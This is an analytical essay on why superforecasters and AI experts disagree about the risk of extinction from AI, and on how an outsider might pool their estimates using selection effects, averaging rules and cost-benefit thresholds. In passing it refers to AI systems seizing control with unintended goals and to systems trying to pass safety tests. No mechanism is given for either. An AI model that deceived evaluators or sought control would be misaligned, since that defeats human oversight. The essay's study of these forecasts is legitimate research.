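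More knowledge would probably narrow the gap but leave most of it. Better forecasts of AI progress would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to between 1% and 2%, as calculated earlier, and the skeptics might also drop some of their claims about robots and training data if they knew more. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument already expected powerful AI and thought it would be hard to make safe, and they still put the risk at 1%.

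However, nobody in these studies became an AI expert. Eighty hours is enough to learn what specialists believe and repeat their reasons, but not to judge whether a training method will give a system lasting goals or whether a safety test can catch a system that is trying to pass it. Some skeptics admitted that they lacked expertise, and one wrote of a question about the price of computing power, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here." Years of technical work might change superforecasters' minds even though reading did not.

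There is some reason to doubt that superforecasters' estimates are low because they know too little about AI. Two of the 11 skeptics were domain experts, and the concerned group included generalist researchers, so technical knowledge didn't neatly divide the sides. A proper test would randomly choose some superforecasters to spend a year working on AI systems and see whether their estimates rose more than the others' did. It would also help to know which style of reasoning works better on other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't.

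## How much of the gap comes from who was asked?

Neither the tournament's experts nor its superforecasters were a random sample. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study the danger, and so more likely to be recruited as experts on it. The superforecasters earned their title by forecasting other subjects, then volunteered to spend months on human extinction. Either group's median could have been quite different if its members had been recruited differently.

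### Recruiting the experts

The tournament recruited partly by open invitation. *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which Phil Tetlock's research team wrote when the tournament had a different name, asked interested people to leave an email address. Open invitations tend to attract people who already care about the subject. According to FRI's report on the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways of doing good, and many regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

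Suppose that people who attend such meetups give estimates ten times as high as otherwise similar people who don't. The experts' attendance rate was 33 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', which would raise the experts' typical estimate (the geometric mean) by a factor of 10^0.33, or about 2.1, relative to the superforecasters'. The actual ratio for AI extinction was about eight. For attendance to explain the whole gap, attendees would have to give estimates about 500 times as high as otherwise similar people.

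But the 42% covers experts on all the tournament's subjects, and the rate may have been higher among the 30 or so who specialized in AI. If 80% of those had attended, the same tenfold difference would produce a ratio of about five, which would account for most of the gap. Attendance is only a rough sign of what people believed before they signed up. Selection was much stronger, and deliberate, in the 2023 follow-up, where FRI found the concerned group mainly through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

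### Do quiet years favor people who expect little change?

The original superforecasters qualified mostly on short-range political questions from the early 2010s. Forecasters who lean toward "no change" tend to make small, repeated gains in their scores on such questions.

A small scoring advantage can greatly affect who is selected when only the top 2% qualify. Suppose half of all volunteers tend to expect change, the other half tend to expect none, and the two groups are otherwise equally able. If expecting no change raises scores by half a standard deviation in a quiet period, people with that tendency will make up more than three quarters of the top 2%. In a turbulent period, the same contest would mostly select people who expect change. Forecasters selected in quiet years might therefore give low estimates of AI risk partly because they tend to expect no change.

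A lean toward no change can't fully explain how people became superforecasters. The period included surprises, such as Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and the superforecasters were better than other people at telling which events would happen, which a blanket lean toward no change doesn't help with. In 2022 they also expected far more progress on hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred. The contest couldn't directly favor people who say 0.38% over people who say 3%, because their scores would be nearly identical. So the theory works only if a general lean toward no change also lowers people's estimates of AI risk.

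There seems to be no direct test of this theory. One could compare how worried about AI forecasters are when they did best on questions where little changed and when they did best on questions where a lot did. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that accuracy on the 38 resolved tournament questions did not correlate with estimates of existential risk. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so a lean toward no change should have improved accuracy. If that lean also made people less worried, the most accurate participants should have given the lowest estimates of risk, but they didn't. This is mild evidence against the theory, though the data are noisy and a lean toward change helped on the AI questions.

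Two other kinds of selection could have affected the superforecasters' median. Some superforecasters who became worried about AI may have gone to work on the problem and been counted as experts instead, which would lower the median. Volunteering could raise it, since superforecasters who find the subject silly probably won't spend four months on it. Nobody has measured either effect. Some participants also doubted that the organizers were strict about who counted as a superforecaster. One wrote that they had apparently been classed as a superforecaster by mistake, but a few anonymous comments aren't enough to show that this was common.

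### Asking other people

AI Impacts, a research organization whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, according to its *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues for AI research. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

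Only 15% of the researchers invited replied, so the results could be heavily biased. About half of those who replied gave 5% or more. If only a quarter of the others would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 29%, and the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts has a good answer to this. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, and they had no obvious reason to answer a survey because they feared AI. Grace also reports in the journal version that 48% of researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

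The 5% figure is less reliable than the sample. The broadest wording got a median of 5%, while one of two narrower wordings got 10%, although a narrower event can't be more likely. The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. If researchers were working out the risk from their other beliefs, a 13-year shift should probably have changed their estimate. Many of them may write 5% to mean "unlikely but serious". AI Impacts fairly replies that someone who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%. The researchers also disagreed widely. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence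 at 10%*.

Self-selected audiences give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard University almost the same question. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, gave a median estimate of 25%. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas.

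Other forecasters also differ from the superforecasters. Samotsvety is a small forecasting team with a strong record on short-range questions. In September 2022, 13 of its members estimated a 25% chance of "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, meaning that AI systems with goals nobody intended would seize control. Forecasts on Metaculus, which is open to anyone, are closer to the tournament's. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users' mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points from AI.

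| Group (number answering) | How they came to be asked | Question | Date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (88) | Top forecasters who volunteered | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | October 2022 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (29) | Recruited for knowledge of AI, and volunteered | Same | October 2022 | 3% |
| Samotsvety (13) | Members of one forecasting team | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before advanced AI exists | September 2022 | 25% (group figure) |
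| Metaculus users | Anyone who signs up | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, share due to AI | March 2026 | About 3% (mean) |
| Published AI researchers (1,321) | Authors at six leading venues, 15% of whom replied | AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Autumn 2023 | 5% |
| Harvard audience | Came to an event on AI risk | Almost the same as the researchers' question | 2025–26 | 40–60% |
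| AI safety leaders (59) | Invited to a summit, and agreed to share their answers | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | February 2026 | 25% |

Only the first two groups answered the same question. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their 25% covers every cause. It also includes futures in which people survive but have no control, and one respondent put extinction below 10% while giving permanent disempowerment a significant chance. The researchers' question had no deadline. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported their answer as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts accepts that those headlines are misleading, because some respondents had other disasters in mind and the share who meant literal extinction may be low.

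### How much of the gap goes away

The fairest comparison uses AI catastrophe, because FRI asked both a narrow and a broad group of experts about it. The tournament's AI experts gave it a 12% chance by 2100, the much broader LEAP panel gave it 5%, and the tournament's superforecasters gave it 2.13%. The narrow group's estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and the broad group's was 2.3 times. Broadening the sample removes about half of the gap measured in ratios and about 70% measured in percentage points, as the difference falls from 9.9 points to 2.9.

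The LEAP experts answered in 2026, after several years of faster progress than most people expected. If that progress made them more worried, they would have given less than 5% in 2022, and selection would explain more than half of the gap. But the panel also includes economists and policy specialists who may know less about AI than the people on the earlier panel, so some of the difference between the two panels' answers could be due to knowledge.

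The result is similar for loss of control. The safety leaders' median of 25% is five times the researchers' 5%, which is five times the 1% that superforecasters gave when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2023. The researchers therefore fall halfway between the other two groups in ratio terms, but this is partly luck because the questions match so badly. For extinction alone, nobody has asked a broad sample of researchers the tournament's question. If a fifth of the researchers' 5% is literal extinction, their estimate would be 1%, under three times the superforecasters' tournament estimate. If half of it is, their estimate would be 2.5%, and broadening the sample would have closed very little of the gap.

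Changing which forecasters are asked affects the gap at least as much as changing which experts are asked. Metaculus users' 3% equals the tournament experts' median, but it is a mean, which a few high answers can raise substantially. Among the AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median. If Metaculus forecasts are equally skewed, their median would be about 1%, which is two to three times the superforecasters' figure.

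Samotsvety's 25% is much further away. Some of the difference comes from the question, since an AI takeover could leave most people alive. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also considered a permanent loss of human power, and they gave existential catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2070. They put the chance that losing power would be an existential catastrophe at only 40%, so their figure for the loss of power itself might be about 2.5%. That is still a tenth of Samotsvety's estimate, and the 30 extra years in Samotsvety's forecast are unlikely to account for the rest.

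The superforecasters' figures come from more people, and those in the tournament could win prizes. Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on AI and knew more about the technology. They published their estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, which suggests that they were subject to some of the same selection effects as the experts. Forecasters with good records evidently disagree about AI, so an outsider who decides to trust skilled forecasters still has to choose which ones.

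### Selection doesn't show who is right

The experts' estimates aren't necessarily too high just because worried people become experts. People can also enter a field because the evidence convinced them. The doctors who campaigned against smoking in the 1950s were not a random sample of doctors, but they were right about smoking. Campaigners against fluoride in drinking water also chose their cause, and most of their claims turned out to be wrong.

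Selection makes a group's opinion less informative. Suppose 60% of people who study the case for AI risk would find it convincing if the danger were real, and 20% would if it weren't. Suppose also that everyone who is convinced goes to work in the field, and nobody else does. If you learn that a randomly chosen reader was convinced, your odds that the danger is real should triple. But learning that someone in the field is convinced shouldn't change your odds, because everyone there would be convinced either way. In Goldman's formula for the strength of testimony, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1.

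We would like to know how many people seriously studied the case for AI extinction risk and weren't persuaded. They rarely appear in surveys of experts, since most of them went on to do something else. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. This could be because the arguments persuade people, but people who are already worried also tend to keep thinking about the subject. The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up studied the case and hardly changed their estimates, but FRI had picked them because those estimates were low.

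A broader sample is not neutral either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, and people who expected AI to cause human extinction might never have entered the field. Published researchers also know less about the risk than their job suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. They are also not especially good at predicting AI progress, as shown by their estimate of 2054 for a Millennium Prize solution.

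If an outsider decides that recruitment explains the experts' 3%, she should move back toward her estimate from before she heard it. If that was 2%, learning that the experts were a worried group gives her no reason to drop to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Likewise, learning that superforecasters tend to expect little change would give her no reason to rise to 3%.

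## How should an outsider weight the two groups?

An outsider who gives some credit to both groups has to combine their two estimates into one. Formulas for doing this are called pooling rules, and two common ones can give very different results when the probabilities are small.

### Averages and odds

The simpler rule takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If the superforecasters say *s*, the experts say *e*, and the superforecasters get a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the pooled probability is

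*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *e*

With equal weights, 0.38% and 3% give 0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.69%.

The other rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 0.38% becomes 0.003814, or about 1 to 262, and 3% becomes 0.03093, or about 1 to 32. The square root of their product is 0.01086, or about 1 to 92. Dividing that by one plus itself converts it back to a probability, 1.07%. With unequal weights, the combined odds are the product of each group's odds raised to the power of its weight.

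The table applies both rules to the tournament's medians and to the final medians from FRI's 2023 follow-up, which were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group.

| Weight on the less worried group | 0.38% and 3%, averaged | 0.38% and 3%, by odds | 0.12% and 20%, averaged | 0.12% and 20%, by odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.35% | 1.80% | 15% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% | 10% | 1.7% |
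| 75% | 1.04% | 0.64% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 0.64% | 0.47% | 2.1% | 0.20% |

When the two groups' estimates are far apart, the rule for combining them can matter more than the weights. With equal weights, switching from the average of the probabilities to the geometric mean of the odds cuts the follow-up's pooled estimate from 10% to 1.7%. Giving the skeptics three times as much weight as the other group, while still averaging probabilities, cuts it to 5.1%.

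Averaging makes sense if the outsider thinks one group has the right number but doesn't know which. Her weight *w* is then the probability that the superforecasters are right, and the formula follows from the rules of probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks each group has part of the truth. The geometric mean of odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10 is 1 to 100, which is halfway between them in the sense that it takes as much evidence to get from the lowest odds to the middle as from the middle to the highest.

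Supporters of the geometric mean like that it gives the same answer whether people pool their estimates before or after learning something new. With an ordinary average, the order can matter. Suppose a discovery is five times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. If the follow-up's two groups update first, they move to 0.6% and 56%, which average 28%. If the outsider averages first and then updates, she gets 36%. The answers differ only because she kept the groups' weights equal after the discovery. The concerned group gave the discovery a higher chance than the skeptics did, so its weight should rise from 50% to 64%, and then both methods give 36%.

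*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities instead. In its example, a person hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell whom to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, which the author considers a bad answer.

Geometric means of the parts of a risk also may not add up to the geometric mean of the whole. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% consists of 0.1% for AI systems acting on their own and 0.28% for human misuse, while the experts' 3% consists of 2.9% and 0.1%. Pooling each part by odds gives 0.54% and 0.17%, which add up to 0.71% instead of the 1.07% for the whole. Arithmetic means of the parts always add up to the arithmetic mean of the whole. A single answer of exactly zero also makes the geometric mean zero, and six superforecasters in the tournament gave that answer.

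On ordinary questions, the geometric mean has a slightly better record. In a 2014 study led by Ville Satopää, the geometric mean of the odds beat both the average and the median on 69 geopolitical questions. It also did better than the average on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122. But when all the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the two rules rarely differ by more than about three percentage points, so these results are weak evidence about how to pool 0.12% with 20%.

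Averaging the two groups' estimates seems the better choice. The groups spent months reading each other's arguments and still disagreed about whether to start from precedent or from how a very capable AI system would behave. That looks more like a conflict between rival theories, at least one of them badly wrong, than like two groups each holding half of the same evidence. Averaging is imperfect, though, because some participants had probably already moved their numbers toward the other side, so an outsider who averages them hedges a second time.

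Anyone who averages the two groups' estimates should probably use each group's mean instead of its median. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out how widely the tournament's AI experts disagreed. A quarter of them put extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's estimate. With those quartiles and a median of 3%, the experts' mean must be at least about 3.8%.

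### How much weight keeps the estimate low?

An outsider who wants to average and still end up below 1% needs

*w* > (*e* − 1%) ÷ (*e* − *s*).

Suppose an outsider wants to know how much weight she must give the superforecasters for a weighted average of the two groups' estimates to be 1%. If the superforecasters' estimate is 0.38% and the experts' is 3%, the weight is about 76% (2 ÷ 2.62). If the experts' estimate is 20%, it is about 97% (19 ÷ 19.62), so she would have to be nearly certain that the superforecasters are right. If she used a weighted geometric mean of the odds instead, the weights would be only 53% and 77%.

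Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, really gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

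Even careful work can contain mistakes. The safety case for a particle collider in New York relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so our survival was weaker evidence than it had seemed. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk stayed tiny. Ord and colleagues also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

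The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far higher than one in a billion, so a very small chance that their reasoning is flawed would barely change it. If that chance were one in a thousand and the true risk in that case were 20%, the total would rise only to 0.40%. The chance of a flaw would have to reach about 3% for the total to pass 1%, but informal arguments about a technology nobody has built yet could easily be that unreliable. If the true risk in the flawed case were 3% instead of 20%, the total would stay below 1% until the chance of a flaw reached about 24%.

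Arguments for high estimates can be flawed too, but allowing for that possibility changes a high estimate by a much smaller factor than a low one. If there is an even chance that the case for either figure is flawed and the other figure is right, the average of 20% and 0.38% is about 10%, which is half the high estimate and 27 times the low one.

Many people distrust this kind of averaging because any sufficiently alarming claim seems to dominate the result. If a stranger announces a 50% chance that a new vaccine will end humanity, giving him a weight of 2% is enough to put the risk at 1%. The best reply is that 2% is far too much, because the weight is the probability that he is right, and preachers and cranks who predict the end of the world have a very poor record. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil. They answer that when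 an action has no plausible way to destroy the world, not acting seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel.

This reply works, but it means the outsider has to look at the claims before choosing weights. An estimate of 50% needs better support than one of 3%. People who worry about AI at least describe a mechanism, and many know the technology well, so a weight of one in ten thousand would be hard to defend.

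Pooling by the geometric mean of the odds has the opposite problem, since one overconfidently low estimate can dominate the result. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001% instead of 0.38%, their simple average with the experts' 3% would have fallen only from 1.69% to 1.5%, but the pooled estimate would have fallen from 1.07% to 0.018%.

### Treating each estimate as evidence

Both rules always give an answer between the two estimates, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Suppose two doctors know that 1% of patients have a disease. Each runs a different, independent test on the same patient, and each result is ten times as likely if the patient is ill. Each doctor will put the chance of disease at about 9%, but someone who knows both results should put it at about 50%. *Support for geometric pooling* reports a proof that when people start from a shared view, averaging with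 fixed positive weights can't match what a Bayesian would conclude from their opinions, except in trivial cases.

A Bayesian outsider starts with her own estimate and treats each group's estimate as imperfect evidence. She needs to know how far off each group's estimates usually are, whether they tend to be too high or too low, and whether the two groups' errors are correlated.

The outsider should first correct for predictable bias. In the earlier calculation, allowing for faster AI progress raised the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1.2%. If she also thinks that recruitment doubled the experts' estimate, she would cut their 3% to 1.5%. The two groups then nearly agree, and both pooling rules give a little over 1.3%. But the halving is a guess. If she thinks the experts became worried because the evidence convinced them, she would keep their 3%, and the average would be 2.1%.

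Next come reliability and overlap. Measure errors on the odds scale, so that being off by a factor of ten counts the same at any level. Let σ*s* and σ*e* be the typical sizes of the two groups' errors and ρ the correlation between them. The best weight on the superforecasters' log odds is

(σ*e*² − ρσ*s*σ*e*) ÷ (σ*s*² + σ*e*² − 2ρσ*s*σ*e*).

Suppose the superforecasters are typically off by a factor of five and the experts by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, the superforecasters should get 67% of the weight. If the correlation is 0.5, they should get 82%. At a correlation of 0.7, they should get all of it, because including the experts' estimate would only add error. If the error sizes are reversed, the experts should get these weights instead. Nobody has measured these errors for forecasts about 2100, so the weights the formula gives depend on the outsider's own assumptions.

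An outsider who still doubts the pooled estimate should usually raise it a little, for the same reason that she should raise a single expert's tiny probability when she doubts it.

The number of people in each group matters much less than one might expect. If *N* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the limit for large groups as 1 ÷ ρ. A hundred forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth only about three independent ones, and a million wouldn't be worth many more.

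| Correlation between errors | Worth of 30 AI experts | Worth of 88 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Pooling forecasts cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the upper bounds on the value of a group with shared errors "tend to be remarkably low." Nearly all the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress and overestimated green technology, so their errors were clearly far from independent.

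### What other people do

Clancy gives the superforecasters about 75% of the weight, though for biological risks rather than AI. In his model, using the experts' extinction estimates, faster science is a mistake if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of today's global welfare. With the superforecasters' estimates, that threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years. He favors the superforecasters and concludes that extinction risk shouldn't drive decisions about science.

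But even a 25% chance that the experts are right raises the estimated risk a lot. Averaging the two annual risks with Clancy's weights gives 0.0058%, about 36 times the superforecasters' figure and a quarter of the experts'. The threshold would then be very roughly 400 to 2,000 years, and many people think the future is worth more than that. Clancy acknowledges that a small chance of an enormous loss could decide the matter. He declines to do the full calculation because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience, and he recommends pursuing faster science and lower risks as separate goals. That advice is sensible when both are possible, but it doesn't help much when they conflict.

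Larsen, at the other extreme, gives superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight. Even if he is right that they know much less about AI than he does, a less accurate source can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose their errors are twice as large as his on the odds scale. By the formula above, they should get no weight only if the correlation between their errors and his is at least 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, they should get about 14%. Superforecasters think about AI very differently from people in Larsen's field, so a low correlation is plausible. But a 14% weight on their 0.38% would only lower an estimate of 3% to 2.6%.

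One member of the Samotsvety forecasting team ranks sources instead of giving them weights. People with excellent judgment who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith, come first. Samotsvety's own combined forecast is second, and the superforecasters' is third. AI specialists with good judgment who haven't spent long on the question come fourth, though the forecaster is unsure about their place. The forecaster gives little weight to Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers, because many Metaculus users forecast quickly on lots of questions and most researchers don't consider forecasting the effects of powerful AI their job.

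The list usefully requires both good judgment and knowledge of the subject. But the forecaster decides who has good judgment, and people who spend years on AI risk mostly do so because they think it is high. The forecaster also admits bias about Samotsvety's place on the list. And the ranking provides no way to resolve disagreements among the top sources. Carlsmith's original report put the risk at 5% by 2070, while Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

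Carlsmith moved somewhat toward the superforecasters who reviewed his argument, but not far. Partial deference is easy to defend, but his is hard to check because he didn't attach a weight to it. Giving them a third of the weight would have moved his 5% to 3.7% by averaging the probabilities, or 2.9% by averaging the log odds. Publishing the weight would let other people see whether he defers as much when forecasters are more worried than he is.

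Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not pool the numbers, because they think nobody can justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI and so none should guide public policy. There are no similar past events to count, and there is no tested theory to calculate from, like the one for asteroids. They also argue that a good track record doesn't solve this problem, since errors about tiny probabilities barely change ordinary forecasting scores. In their example, a forecaster who is perfect except that she never goes below 1% would have to make about a trillion forecasts, on events of every likelihood, before her Brier score was reliably worse than a perfect forecaster's. If they had to choose, they would take the superforecasters' numbers over the experts', though they suspect both are too high.

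Their best argument is that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the release of an AI model should be able to explain why, and "forecasters said 3%" is a poor explanation. They prefer policies that help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

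However, a government that refuses to use a number is still making a judgment. If it declines to restrict AI, it is acting as if the risk is too small to justify restrictions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point by asking how they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody knows the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so their argument doesn't stop an outsider from forming an estimate for her own use.

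In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and journalist Tim Harford objects more to the conversation about AI risk than to the calculations. He asks what a sensible estimate would even look like, and notes that people also make predictions to get attention or improve their reputation. He adds that numbers about AI can distract us from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. He also argues that even an accurate forecast may be useless. He describes a mainframe computer company that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would be using mainframes or laptops and game consoles, which was what it needed to know.

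Harford is right that you can't learn much about what to do from a single probability. Breaking it into steps, as Carlsmith did, is more useful because it shows where a precaution might help. But his complaint that AI distracts attention from nuclear war is hard to assess without at least a rough idea of how large both risks are.

### When the choice changes a decision

Ord and colleagues note that if an event has probability *p* and would kill *N* people, the risk is at least as bad as *p* × *N* certain deaths. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and a program would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth, for example from 3% to 2.7%. Suppose governments are willing to pay $1 million for each life saved, which is low by the standards of rich countries.

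| Risk of AI extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Most the program is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 30 million | 3 million | $3 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $8 trillion |
| 3% | 240 million | 24 million | $24 trillion |

A $100 billion program is easily worth it at all three estimates, so nobody has to settle the dispute before funding it. A $5 trillion measure, perhaps a long slowdown in AI development, is worth it at 1% but not at 0.38%. At $10 trillion, even the choice of pooling rule can determine whether a measure is worth it, since it is at 1.69% but not at 1.07%.

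These limits are very rough. Counting future generations would raise them, while counting the benefits that a slowdown would delay, such as new medicines, would lower them. The assumption that the program cuts the risk by a tenth matters even more. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth, every limit falls tenfold, which is a bigger change than moving from the experts' estimate to the superforecasters'.

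Narayanan and Kapoor warn that reasoning like this resembles Pascal's wager, in which a minuscule chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Their warning is a good reason to ignore a probability of one in a trillion, but the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one in 263. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although Ord and colleagues put the annual chance of a large one at about one in a billion. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' estimate comes to about one in 20,000 a year, almost 50,000 times as high.

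A low estimate may also depend on people taking precautions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagines a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were sure that a mission to deflect it would succeed, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Some skeptics in FRI's studies gave low numbers because they expected people to respond once AI started causing harm. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how high the risk would be without it, and that could be well above 0.38% even if the superforecasters are right.
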